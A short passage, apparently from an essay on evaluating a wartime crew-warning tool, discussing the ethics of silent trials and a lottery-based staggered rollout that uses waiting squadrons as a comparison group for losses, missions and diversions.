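Withholding warnings that might save a crew would be hard to defend during a war, so a silent trial is easier to justify before anyone knows whether the tool is reliable, or with recorded data afterward. Once commanders want to use the tool, they often can't equip every unit on the same day. If they draw lots to decide which squadrons get it first, the squadrons still waiting provide a fair comparison group. Commanders can then compare losses, missions completed and unnecessary diversions over the same weeks, against the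 same enemy. Aircraft losses may be too rare to reveal a difference in that time, but there should be enough diversions and timed warnings to measure.
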